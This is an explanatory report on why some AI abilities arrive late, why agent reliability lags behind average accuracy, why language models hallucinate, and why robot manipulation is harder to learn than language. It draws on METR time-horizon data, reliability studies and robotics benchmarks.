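Skills also build on one another. In *On the Creation of Narrow AI* (2025), Michaud and colleagues found that networks sometimes learn a narrow skill much faster from broad training data, because they also learn the simpler skills it depends on. We therefore can't predict how late an ability will arrive from its frequency alone. A rare skill made of common parts may come early, as in the example of the object on the table.

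### Rare facts

Facts don't combine in this way. Knowing the birthplaces of a thousand painters doesn't tell a model where another one was born.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. For each question in two trivia collections, they counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, they removed some of them and retrained a smaller model, which did worse on the affected questions. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do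 well on the rarest facts from memory.

OpenAI's later results on SimpleQA, a test of short and often obscure factual questions, partly separate the possible causes of improvement.

| Model | Main difference from GPT-4o | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | | 38% |
| o1 | RL and longer thinking | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | larger pretraining run | 63% |
| GPT-4o with web search | a tool | 90% |

GPT-4.5 gained far more than o1, the reverse of what happened in mathematics. That fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding, since longer reasoning can't recover a fact the model never stored. The result also shows that models can improve on rare facts faster than Kandpal and colleagues' estimate might suggest. Web search helped most, though it suits this test unusually well because the questions have short answers that are available online.

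### Is scaling enough?

LeCun's strongest argument is that video is harder to predict than text. A language model can assign a probability to each of the 100,000 or so tokens that might come next, but a video can continue in endlessly many ways, and he says nobody knows how to represent them all properly. Yet an agent that acts in the world has to foresee the results of its actions, the way a driver can picture the car going over a cliff without having to try it. He therefore wants systems that learn a "world model" by observation and use it to plan. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that today's models are useful but will not reach human-level intelligence.

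His proposed design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next and ignores unpredictable detail. There is some evidence that it works. The Decoder reports that a version trained on video could pick out physically implausible events, and a later version let a robot move objects it had not seen before, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. These results show that watching video can teach a model some physics, but they don't rule out language models, which now also train on images, learning it another way.

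Ilya Sutskever objects to how models learn, and his objection applies even to text. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". People learn to program from far less practice than a model needs, and evolution can't have prepared them for programming as it might have for seeing and walking. That suggests people have a better way of learning. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that an age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and a new age of research would begin in 2026.

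The falling losses of 2026 count against Sutskever less than they first appear to, because he never claimed that pretraining could not improve. Anthropic's modest training runs also suggest that research produced a good part of the gain. But that research improved the existing approach rather than replacing it with one that learns as efficiently as people do.

The case for scaling rests mainly on its track record. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human understanding, which he called the "bitter lesson" of AI research. Arithmetic, everyday physics, olympiad mathematics and abstract puzzles all looked like barriers, and neural networks trained by general methods overcame each one. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Models also don't have to learn as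 efficiently as people if developers can supply enough data, and language models may become generally capable before any alternative is ready. If they first become good enough at AI research, they could help find whatever is missing.

Part of this dispute is about what "scaling" means. In 2020 it meant a larger network and more text. Many people who now say that scaling works also count reinforcement learning, longer thinking and tools. The record supports scaling in this broad sense much better than in the narrow one, so Marcus and his critics can both claim to have been right.

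Scaling could become too expensive to be worthwhile before researchers establish whether it has a theoretical limit. In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), Colin Raffel, who worked with Kandpal on rare facts, compares language models to airliners. People once expected planes to keep getting faster, but supersonic travel never became common because it cost too much for the time it saved. If each rarer skill takes dozens of times more compute, developers may reasonably choose not to scale far enough for models to learn some of them.

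### Which explanations held up

Researchers have given five main reasons why some abilities come late: the skill is rare in text, people seldom write it down, success is hard to check, the task demands near-perfect success, or the model would have to learn the skill after training ends.

Rarity in text has been a good predictor of which facts stay hard for models, but a weaker predictor of which skills do. The idea that models can't learn what people seldom write down was wrong about common sense that a model can infer from other text. It remains plausible for the feel of tying a knot, which fits the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines struggle with what small children find easy.

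The best-supported explanation for why some abilities stay hard is that success at them is difficult to check. The steepest gains came in mathematics, programming and puzzles, where answers can be checked and reinforcement learning (RL) works best. Marcus makes the same point about formal verification. However, this evidence is biased, because benchmark designers also prefer questions that a program can mark. Progress on legal strategy or good prose may be faster than it looks, since few tests would detect it.

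High benchmark scores are weak evidence that a model can do tasks where it must succeed almost every time. Marcus points out that METR's best-known chart plots the length of task that a model completes half the time, and that this success rate is far too low for many jobs.

Almost none of these benchmarks tests learning after training. ARC-AGI-2 puts everything the solver needs into one prompt, and FrontierMath problems are independent of each other. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, whereas a new employee spends months learning how a company works. Developers can partly compensate by giving the model notes, longer prompts and search. Rapid progress on the older benchmarks doesn't show how far these can replace learning, which is still an open question.

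## Why does reliability lag behind average ability?

A model is reliable if it succeeds consistently and fails in ways people can predict. A programmer who reviews every change can work well with an AI agent that succeeds 90% of the time, but an airline probably can't let the same agent issue refunds unsupervised, because nobody knows in advance which refunds it will get wrong.

### How errors compound

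Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one mistake anywhere ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps H that a model can complete with overall success rate s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Success per step | 100 steps all correct | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
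|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

In a 2023 debate, Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that the current kind of language model was doomed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew a more hopeful lesson from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a model can complete, though the gain looks trivial on a benchmark of single questions. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of achievable tasks keeps growing exponentially. But this growth requires the error rate to keep halving at regular intervals, and the formula doesn't predict how hard each halving will be.

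### Why one mistake leads to another

The formula assumes that a model is as accurate on the hundredth step as on the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

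Almost every model got the first turn right, but larger models stayed correct for more turns than smaller ones. Even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning. It makes sense for a network trained to continue text, since a page full of wrong sums is likely to be followed by more wrong sums.

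Long histories also reduced accuracy when they contained no errors. Scaling largely solved that problem, and models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns if their history was correct. Scaling did not solve self-conditioning, but Qwen3 models trained with RL to think before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL makes a model aim to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation. Deleting old turns from the prompt also helped, but telling a model to check its own answers did not fully fix the problem.

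Thinking also let models do far more steps in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without writing out its working, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, at a success rate of at least 80%. These 2025 results come from an artificial task that a spreadsheet does perfectly, but they show that a model can fail at a long task even when it can do each part on its own.

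### What recovery from mistakes changes

In the simple formula, one mistake ruins the task, but a programmer who makes a typing error usually sees a test fail and fixes it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If it repairs none of them, its chance of finishing 100 steps is 37%. Repairing half raises the chance to 61%. Repairing nine out of ten leaves only 0.1% of steps causing lasting harm and raises the chance to 90%, the same gain as cutting the mistake rate tenfold.

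To recover from a mistake, a model has to notice it while it can still be undone. METR researchers read transcripts of failed attempts for Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which often repeated actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled when their surroundings gave no clear feedback or when they had to search for relevant information.

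Hamilton (2026), who analysed METR's data, compares the problem to a puzzle about cancer. Large, long-lived mammals have many more cells that could become cancerous than small ones, yet they don't get cancer at a correspondingly higher rate, probably because they evolved better error correction. He thinks scaling may not produce dependable agents unless larger models also become better at suppressing errors.

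### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons measure how a model's success rate falls as real software tasks get longer. METR records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on it several times, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

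Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length, so doubling the length would square that chance. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

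| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (theory) | | | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 9% |

Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon METR had published, but its 80% horizon was shorter than the 32 minutes of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It therefore looked like a large advance on the usual chart, which plots the 50% horizon, but was no improvement for someone who needed 80% success.

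The figures for newer models are less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the collection. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that the tracker's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and showed some abilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

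### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

One explanation for the short 80% horizons is that agents fail most often near the start. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

success at length t = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. He found values of k around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 15% of the 50% horizon, which is closer to the recent figures than the 32% implied by a constant failure rate.

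In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gives up the constant-rate hypothesis because of these results. For a given 50% horizon, a falling rate means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones than a constant rate would. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon would be less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 40 seconds. Ord warns against trusting such numbers, because Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ 20-fold.

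Short 80% horizons are also consistent with a failure rate that stays constant during each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of ten minutes for some agent and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. In the combined results, the 50% horizon is about 43 minutes and the 80% horizon about 7 minutes, a ratio of one sixth. The failure rate seems to fall because successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of constant rates can produce any curve of METR's type whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A steeper curve rules out such a mixture, but a failure rate that rises during a task is consistent with every curve of this type.

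### What repeated runs show

Running the same task several times helps to separate hard tasks from bad luck. A common measure is pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. (It is the strict counterpart of pass@k, which needs only one success.) Two agents with the same average can differ enormously:

| Agent | One run | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 80% | 41% | 17% |
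| Always solves 80% of tasks, never the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The second agent is much easier to use, because a person can learn which tasks to give it. Real agents fall between the two. On tasks that took people 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that all runs agreed for 83% of the model-task pairs in METR's data, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

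Much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore seems to come from differences between tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for four successes in a row was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, an agent would need 84% success on each run to get four in a row half the time, so the four-in-a-row horizon would be shorter than the 80% horizon.

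Zhao also used repeated runs to test whether the failure rate falls as a task goes on. He found no clear evidence of this for any model, and the results for five leading models in METR's older dataset suggested that the rate rises. The evidence is weak because it depends on several assumptions that can't be tested with these data. The apparent rise may also mean only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it. Settling the question would require testing the same tasks at several lengths.

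The way METR fits its curve also widens the gap. METR (2026) explains in a note on its methods that the curve predicts almost perfect success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. This raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from about 9% to at least 22%. Failures on easy tasks are a reliability problem, but they don't mean the model does very badly on two-hour ones.

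### The chart's critics

Marcus accepts that Mythos solves METR's tasks with 50% success, but he considers that standard too low. He says there would be plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled every 204 days, against 207 days for the 50% horizons. If both keep growing at similar rates, models will reach a given task length at 80% success later than at 50%. If the 80% horizon is an eleventh of the 50% horizon and both double every four months, the delay is about 14 months.

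METR expects time horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but can't show that they do. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could determine the result. Marcus's complaint is therefore fair for work that needs 99% success.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's tasks and the human completion times used with them. The tasks are scored automatically and rarely penalize a single mistake. On the half that METR rated messiest, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time, though that result is too old to describe current models. METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

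Witkin also estimates that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, METR's main collection of software problems, had public solutions that models could have memorised. METR says that 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in its current set are public. Leaving out all public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because it did very well on five public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

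His objections to the human times are harder to answer. METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, recruited people largely through its own network, and paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, though it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This criticism therefore weakens a claim that some model can do 12 hours of work more than it weakens the trend of steady doubling. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, an untested bias that could change the trend too.

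The trend may still not carry over to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of agents. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied.

### Has reliability improved with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and divided them into twelve metrics.

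| Dimension | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Small changes in conditions don't cause failure | Reworded instructions, altered data formats, and tools that fail 20% of the time |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches results | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
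| Safety | Failures do little harm | A language model looks for broken rules and grades the damage |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

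Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

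Safety improved more clearly, with recent models breaking far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because a rare disaster can go unnoticed in an average.

The overall score may understate progress. Most models already did nearly as well with faulty tools as with working ones, so the metrics comparing the two had little room to rise. The consistency score also falls when an agent reaches the right answer by different routes, which matters to an auditor but not to most users. The result for repeated success is more worrying because it measures what a customer would notice. Even so, two benchmarks with one agent set-up each are a narrow basis for claims about a whole industry.

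### Why rare facts produce false statements

Models also fail unpredictably by producing plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce factual errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a corpus mentions someone's birthday once or not at all, the model may learn what a birthday sentence looks like without learning the date. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen.

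Their general argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and let the model call a statement true if it gives it a high enough probability. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text overall, and pretraining tends to make it small. An unknown birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that gives every date the same probability gets half the test wrong, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Guessing at random among 365 dates would give about the same rate.

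The theorem doesn't make false statements inevitable in a finished product. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be terrible at predicting text, the ability that pretraining measures. Models also make errors that don't involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", several models gave answers from 2 to 7, although counting the letters in the question gives 1.

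An earlier version of the theory defined truth more narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version counted as fact only what the source of the training documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a truth missing from Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues avoid part of this problem by separating valid statements from errors directly.

### Why tests reward guessing

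Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but it has often done the reverse. Zhou and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that larger models with more post-training avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues blame the way most benchmarks are scored. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

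A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a model has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs x points, its expected score for answering is p − x(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than x/(1 + x). To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the examiner should set

x = t/(1 − t)

A 75% threshold needs a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, because at exactly 75% confidence the expected gain of 0.75 equals the expected loss of 0.25 × 3. A 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9 points, and a 99% threshold needs 99.

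Consider a test of 100 questions. A model has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 25% chance on the other 40. On average, it would score as follows:

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 67 | 33 | 0 | 67 | −32 |
| Answer only above 75% | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

The guesser makes eleven times as many false statements but still scores higher under the usual scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

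Changing the scores would only work if a model's confidence were informative, and the 2026 measurements by Rabanser and colleagues are mixed. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that answers they give with 80% confidence are right closer to 80% of the time. But a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't help in deciding which answers to withhold. For that, a model must give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Recent models do this better on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

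### What more pretraining can fix

More pretraining should reduce errors that come from missing knowledge or weak skills. GPT-4.5, for example, made a large gain on SimpleQA's obscure questions. Larger models also kept a running total for longer and handled long histories better. But a bigger corpus also brings new facts that appear only once, so models will always lack some knowledge.

Making long tasks dependable by scaling pretraining alone would take an enormous amount of compute. If errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss in the Chinchilla formula, cutting them tenfold would take about three million times the compute. This is a rough illustration, because loss on ordinary text may be a poor guide to errors in an agent's work. Still, METR's 50% horizon grew twelvefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, released about a year later, and compute can't have grown by anything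 close to three million times in that period. Reasoning training, tools and better methods probably account for much of the gain.

Guessing and self-conditioning depend most on training goals. RL that penalised confident errors could train a model to use its existing internal estimates of uncertainty, and results from thinking models show that self-conditioning is avoidable. Nobody has found an equally clear remedy for inconsistency between runs.

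Tools and checks can improve reliability without any change to the model. A calculator adds numbers correctly, a search can supply a birthday, and a test can catch a broken program before anyone uses it. A check has to find errors that the model would miss, so asking a model to review its own program helps less than running it. Where no easy check exists, as with much legal or medical advice, a person still has to review the answer, which limits how much work the model can save.

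## Why is physical action harder to learn than language?

A language model that writes a faulty program can run a test and try again, but a robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake. Robots therefore need to be highly reliable, but they have far less training data than language models do.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests, yet it was hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, so these skills feel effortless even though they are very complex. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it may seem hard mainly because people are not very good at it.

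### What text and video leave out

A network can't learn movement from text as it learns grammar, partly because people seldom write physical skills down and words describe them badly. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from the robotics company Generalist AI, gives the example of pressing two Lego bricks together. Showing someone exactly how to do this is far easier than telling them.

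Video records movement but not touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist and iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks makes this central to his case against current humanoid robots. He describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic. She can see everything and still feel forces in the rest of her hand, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Engineers can record and replay sound and pictures, but they have no comparable technology for touch.

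Physical actions also have to happen on time. A language model can take ten minutes to answer, but a robot has only a fraction of a second to react when a cup slips. GEN-1.5, Generalist's model from August 2026, outputs movements at 100 steps a second.

Movements are also continuous, unlike tokens, which makes it harder to learn from people who do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the people in the training data reach around a bottle on the left and half on the right. A network that minimises its average error may steer between the two paths and knock the bottle over. A language model choosing between two equally common tokens would give each a probability of one half and then pick one.

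Finally, physical practice is slow and expensive. RL on a maths problem can run thousands of attempts at once, and a failed attempt uses only computer time. A robot has to make each attempt in real time, may break something, and often needs a person to put everything back. Small errors also compound over a long task, as they do for software agents.

### A gap of 100,000 years

Robot training data usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. In the *Science Robotics* editorial *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated dataset anyone had reported held about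 one year of data and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 10.5 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 80,000 years to finish them, and the images would add more time.

Companies have since reported much larger collections:

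| Data | Reported | Hours | Years | Goldberg's 100,000 years is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset | August 2025 | about 9,000 | 1 | 100,000 times |
| Ambi Robotics' package sorters | 2025 | 193,000 | 22 | 4,500 times |
| Generalist's GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 times |
| Generalist's GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 | 1,800 times |
| Nature Will's Natura-1 | October 2026 | over 1 million | 114 | 880 times |

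Counted in hours, the gap shrank about a hundredfold in 14 months, but most of the new data differs from what Goldberg counted, which was video paired with a robot's motion commands. Generalist pretrained GEN-0 and GEN-1 without robot data, using recordings from cheap devices that people wore as they worked. The million hours that Nature Will (2026) announced in a press release are also first-person recordings of people. Ambi's data does come from working robots, but they mostly sort packages.

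The gap is still large. In late 2025 Generalist was collecting more than 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, reaching Goldberg's figure would take about 1,700 years. If the largest dataset doubled every year from Natura-1's million hours, it would reach that figure in just under ten years.

Nobody knows whether robots need 100,000 years of practice, though. People learn to cook with far less, and much web text doesn't help with cooking anyway. A robot's model can also start from a network already trained on web text and images.

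### From camera image to motor command

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model by taking a vision-language model, trained on text and captioned images, and training it further on recordings of physical tasks. While the robot operates, the software cuts each camera image into small patches and converts each patch, and each token of the instruction, into a list of numbers. The network takes in these lists, along with the current positions of the robot's joints, and outputs the next movement.

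Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and predicted them as if they were words. Google's Gemini Robotics (2025) also added physical actions to what a Gemini model could output. Many newer designs use a separate part of the network, often called an action expert, that starts from random numbers and refines them into a short, smooth path for every joint. Different random starts can lead to different paths, so the robot can pass a bottle on the left or right instead of hitting it. The robot follows the path briefly, takes new camera images, and repeats the process.

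Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a more elaborate version. One model breaks a task, such as cooking a sweet potato, into smaller instructions. A simple world model then generates an image of how the scene should look after the current step, and the main model works out movements that would produce that scene. During training, the main model also receives labels for the speed and quality of each recorded attempt, so the company can train it on clumsy attempts and still ask for quick, careful work later.

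The company's air fryer test gives an idea of what such a model keeps from earlier training. Nobody had collected demonstrations of the task. Told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers later trained the instruction-writing model on several of these coaching sessions, and the robot could then do the task without a coach. When they searched the training data for air fryers, they found two recordings of a robot closing one and a few from a public dataset. They think the rest of what the model had learned about air fryers probably came from web text and images.

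Pretraining on language and images seems to help a robot recognise objects and understand requests, but it can't teach the robot how a jar lid feels. Generalist also doubts that such pretraining is the best foundation for movement, and says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on physical data.

### What developers report

Generalist compared GEN-1 with its previous model and with a version that had no pretraining:

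| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist also filmed it in long runs without human intervention, folding 86 T-shirts, folding more than 200 boxes and packing more than 1,800 blocks. If a run of 200 boxes contained no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5%. Even at a 1% failure rate, a robot that folds a box every 12 seconds would spoil about three an hour. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99% success, and that others would need a higher rate to be useful.

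Its next model, GEN-1.5, learns new tasks faster but less reliably. The researchers put a single demonstration, 3 to 12 seconds long, into the model's short-term memory and asked the robot to do the same. Across ten simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time. After ten small training updates on five minutes of data per task, the rate was 83%.

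Physical Intelligence tested whether π0.7 could transfer a skill to a different machine. The company had recordings of a small two-armed robot folding laundry, but none of a pair of heavy industrial arms doing so. The Decoder reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with the industrial arms in 80% of attempts. That matched expert human operators who averaged 375 hours of experience but were trying the job on those arms for the first time. This is good evidence that the skill transferred, but a robot that fails on one shirt in five is too unreliable for a commercial laundry.

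All these companies chose the tasks and ran the tests themselves, and they have models to sell.

### What outside tests found

In late 2026, outside testers began to find that general-purpose language models could beat models built for robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model gets five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it has written.

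Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports results for nine models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 46.2. All nine earned full marks for finding their way through a warehouse, and Astra also earned full marks for playing a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms instead of gripping it with the fingers. In a separate trial with a fragile dish, seven of the nine broke it at least once, despite a warning in the instructions.

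A separate program kept the robot balanced, so the models did not have to learn to walk. The grasping failures are also hard to interpret, because contact between hands and objects is the part of physics simulators most often get wrong.

RoboDojo, an academic benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, gave similar results. The original GPT-6 Astra briefly led it, ahead of specialised models from companies such as Physical Intelligence. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that need precision, such as putting tubes into a rack. The specialised models showed the opposite pattern. A few more precision tasks could have put another model first.

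Tests on real robots are smaller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) found that Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts to select objects with a two-armed robot, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt with Astra cost about $5, and the team had to adjust the set-up to cope with its delays. In another experiment, described by Laurente-Ticong, Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and used $164 of computing per attempt. With added tools for changing speed and sending several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, in 4 minutes and for $13. Some of the difficulty therefore lay in the software around the model. However, ten attempts are too few to measure reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of only 70% would have about a 1 in 35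 chance of succeeding in all ten.

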